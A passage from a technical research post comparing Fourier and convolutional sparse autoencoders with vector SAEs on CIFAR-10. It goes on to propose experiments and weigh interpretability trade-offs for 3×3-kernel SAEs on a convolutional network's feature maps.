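With the same $k$, the Fourier SAE reconstructs whole CIFAR-10 images much better than the vector SAE. At $k=50$, it explains 40.8% of the variance, compared with 17.7% for the vector SAE. But each of its 50 latents can be active at about five positions, so it uses about 250 active coefficients, while the vector SAE uses 50. The comparison changes when both use the same number of coefficients.

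| Active coefficients per image | Vector SAE | Fourier SAE |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 | 17.7% | 19.2% |
| About 500 | 58.4% | 50.8% |
| About 1,000 | 72.1% | 62.2% |

The Fourier SAE is slightly ahead at the smallest budget and clearly behind at the others. Tolooshams and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of sparsity are not equivalent and say they compare efficiency in terms of reusable concepts. This is reasonable if someone has to inspect every latent. Comparing the models at equal numbers of coefficients is a fairer way to judge how compact the codes are, though it arguably still favors the Fourier SAE because it doesn't count the location that comes with each of that model's coefficients.

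The comparison with convolutional SAEs is about kernel size. Tolooshams and colleagues scored each kernel by how concentrated its weights are, then measured how much the median score varied as $k$ changed. A low variance means that the typical kernel is about equally concentrated at every sparsity level.

| Kernels, on 32×32 images | Best variance explained | Variance of the median score (×10⁻⁴) |
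|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 5×5 | 60.2% | 6.66 |
| Convolutional, 10×10 | 67.8% | 35.5 |
| Convolutional, 15×15 | 71.0% | 69.7 |
| Convolutional, 20×20 | 84.5% | 71.0 |
| Fourier, 24 modes | 79.5% | 1.04 |
| Fourier, all 32 modes | 94.5% | 0.03 |

Larger kernels reconstruct better but change more with $k$. The Fourier SAE with all modes does best on both measures, though its kernels are as large as the image. A 5×5 kernel for colour images has 75 weights, while one that covers the image has 3,072, so some of the difference in reconstruction must come from kernel size. The paper reports only 85.4% for what appears to be the same Fourier configuration in another experiment, which would put it about level with the 20×20 kernels. The 5×5 row is the most relevant to feature maps, since a 3×3 kernel covers a similarly small part of a 28×28 grid.

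The spatial models take more time and memory to train than vector SAEs. On 32×32 images with 1,000 latents, the Fourier SAE processed 1,515 images per second in training, while the vector SAE processed 10,551. On inputs of 2,048 numbers with 10,000 latents, the Fourier SAE trained 13 to 18 times more slowly than the vector SAE and used about 9 GB of memory instead of 0.5 GB. Varying domain sparsity had almost no effect on speed.

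Tolooshams and colleagues argue for comparing compute at equal reconstruction quality, where their method needs about a tenth as many latents. On 16×16 patches, the Fourier SAE with 1,000 latents trained on 5,512 images per second, and the vector SAE with 10,000 latents trained on 11,308. The vector SAE therefore still trains about twice as fast, although the two encode new images at nearly the same speed.

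### Images with shuffled pixels

To find a case in which their method should fail, Tolooshams and colleagues also applied one fixed random permutation to the pixels of every CIFAR-10 image. Each pixel keeps its statistics, but neighbouring pixels are no longer related, and no pattern can recur at a shifted location.

Shuffling barely affected the vector SAE, because it does not use the spatial arrangement. On 8×8 patches, shuffling reduced the variance explained by a Fourier SAE with six modes from 81.9% to 67.3% at $k=1000$. Raising $k$ did not help, because this SAE keeps only the low frequencies and shuffling spreads the signal over all of them. With all modes, the loss on patches disappeared by $k=200$. On full images, the loss was 15.3 percentage points at $k=50$ and still 4.9 at $k=1000$.

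The Fourier SAE still outperformed the vector SAE on shuffled full images, explaining 25.5% of the variance at $k=50$ compared with 17.9%. Shuffled pixels have no spatial structure to exploit, so this remaining advantage must come from something else, most likely the extra coefficients.

### From images to feature maps

Tolooshams and colleagues trained their SAEs on images, image patches and artificial signals. They suggest applying their method to networks' internal activations but did not do so. Their vector SAE also can't stand in for a flattened SAE, because it encodes a whole image or patch rather than a single position. A flattened SAE on a photograph would encode the three colour values of one pixel at a time, which would be pointless. Only feature maps have enough information at each position for 1×1 kernels to be competitive.

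No published SAE seems to use spatial decoder kernels for the activations of a convolutional classifier, although my search was limited to papers since 2024 and may have missed one. The standard training sample is still the channel vector at a single position. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) uses a convolutional network for microscope images of neurons, chosen over a transformer partly for its spatial locality, but still trains its SAEs on one channel vector at a time.

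Spatial-SAE, by Mencattini and colleagues, comes somewhat closer to a convolutional autoencoder because its encoder uses neighbouring patches of a vision transformer. These neighbours can influence which latents are active, but each atom still covers only one position.

The nearest precedent is the stacked version of the winner-take-all autoencoder. Makhzani and Frey trained one convolutional autoencoder on digits, pooled its code maps, and trained a second, with 2,048 kernels of size 3×3, on the pooled maps. The second autoencoder learned from network activations, but the network was itself an autoencoder and the aim was to classify digits. The stacked features gave a classification error of 0.48%, compared with 0.64% for one layer.

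### A fair comparison

An experiment on mixed3b could settle much of this. The main difficulty is deciding what to hold equal, because a 3×3 kernel has nine times as many weights as a 1×1 atom. Training four SAEs would separate the effect of kernel size from the effect of dictionary size.

| Kernels | Latents | Decoder weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 3,840 | 1.84 million |
| 3×3 | 427 | 1.84 million |
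| 1×1 | 34,560 | 16.6 million |
| 3×3 | 3,840 | 16.6 million |

Rows with the same number of weights also need about the same computation for dense encoding. Comparing the two SAEs with 3,840 latents shows what extended kernels add when the number of latents to inspect is the same.

All four should have the same number of active coefficients per image, selected by the same rule over the whole feature map. Several budgets are worth testing, perhaps from 1,000 to 25,000 coefficients, because the ranking on CIFAR-10 changed between 50 and 500. The advantage of 3×3 kernels should be largest when coefficients are scarce.

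A fifth SAE should combine a 3×3 encoder with a 1×1 decoder. If it matches the fully convolutional SAE, the benefit comes from letting the encoder use neighbouring vectors, and extended atoms are unnecessary. For a few images, one could also find the codes by iterative search instead of with the encoder. If the error is then much lower, the encoder is limiting the model, not the dictionary.

The shuffling test is easy to apply here too, by applying the same permutation to the positions of every feature map and retraining the 1×1 and 3×3 SAEs. The 1×1 SAE should not change. If the 3×3 SAE keeps its advantage over the 1×1 SAE, that advantage has little to do with spatial patterns.

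Reconstruction error on held-out images is the obvious score, but the reconstruction should also work inside the network. After replacing the feature map with its reconstruction, one can run the remaining layers and compute

$$\frac{L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{orig}}},$$

where $L$ is the classification loss with the average channel vector at every position, with the reconstruction, or with the original feature map. A score of 1 means that the reconstruction does no harm. This could rank the SAEs differently from squared error. When a 3×3 SAE misses a coefficient, it leaves out part of the signal at nine neighbouring positions together, and later layers may add up those errors.

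Neither score measures whether the latents are easier to interpret. One direct test is to move a small shape across a plain image pixel by pixel and count how many latents respond. A flattened SAE may use up to nine latents for one pattern at a fixed alignment with the grid, while the convolutional SAE should need about one. Both SAEs can still use different latents for the 64 possible alignments. Several random seeds are necessary because the learned atoms depend on the seed.

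### What an extended atom makes harder

If the 3×3 SAE scored better on these measures, it would represent a corner or the end of a line with one latent where a flattened SAE uses several, so a person would have fewer heat maps to combine. But each latent would no longer correspond to a single direction in channel space, and that correspondence makes flattened SAEs convenient to use.

A flattened atom is a vector of 480 numbers, which one can read by listing its largest channels or comparing it with other directions. A 3×3 kernel has nine such vectors. If they are all multiples of one vector, the kernel is a single direction with a spatial stencil. To measure how close a kernel comes to this, one can take a singular value decomposition of its 9×480 weight matrix and compute the share of its squared weights that a single direction can explain. Kernels with a share near 100% are nearly as easy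 to read as flattened atoms.

Interventions are less precise with a convolutional autoencoder. Removing a flattened latent at one position only requires subtracting its atom there, which leaves all other positions unchanged. Removing a 3×3 kernel changes nine positions, so an edit to a selected region extends past its edge by one position, or 8 pixels. Adding an atom everywhere, a common way to strengthen a feature, can have no effect away from the border. For example, if a kernel has $-d$ in its left column, zeros in the middle and $+d$ in its right column, copies added at every position with equal strength cancel everywhere except at the border.

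Tracing a latent's influence through the weights also gets more complicated. If the next layer has a 3×3 kernel $K$, a flattened atom $d$ affects it by

$$g_u = \sum_c K_{u,c}\, d_c,$$

one number for each of nine offsets $u$. A 3×3 atom can affect it at 25 offsets, and each number is a sum over up to nine pairs of positions. Connecting the latents of two SAEs on either side of that layer takes nine numbers per pair of latents with 1×1 kernels and 49 with 3×3 kernels. (At mixed3b, max pooling comes next, so for both kinds of atom these numbers would only be approximate.)

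Some of these losses could be avoided by penalizing the weights at the outer eight positions of each 3×3 kernel. Each kernel would then stay effectively 1×1 unless a larger extent clearly reduced the reconstruction error. Counting the kernels that still extended beyond 1×1 would give an estimate of how many of the layer's features are spatial arrangements.

Another way to keep the directions is to train a flattened SAE first and then a small convolutional SAE on its code maps, much as Makhzani and Frey stacked their autoencoders. A second-stage kernel might combine a latent for horizontal lines on the left with one for vertical lines on the right, and each of these latents would still be a direction that one can read and edit. However, the second stage could not recover anything the first had left out, and it would have to learn the shifted versions of a pattern from whichever latents the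 flattened SAE assigned to them.
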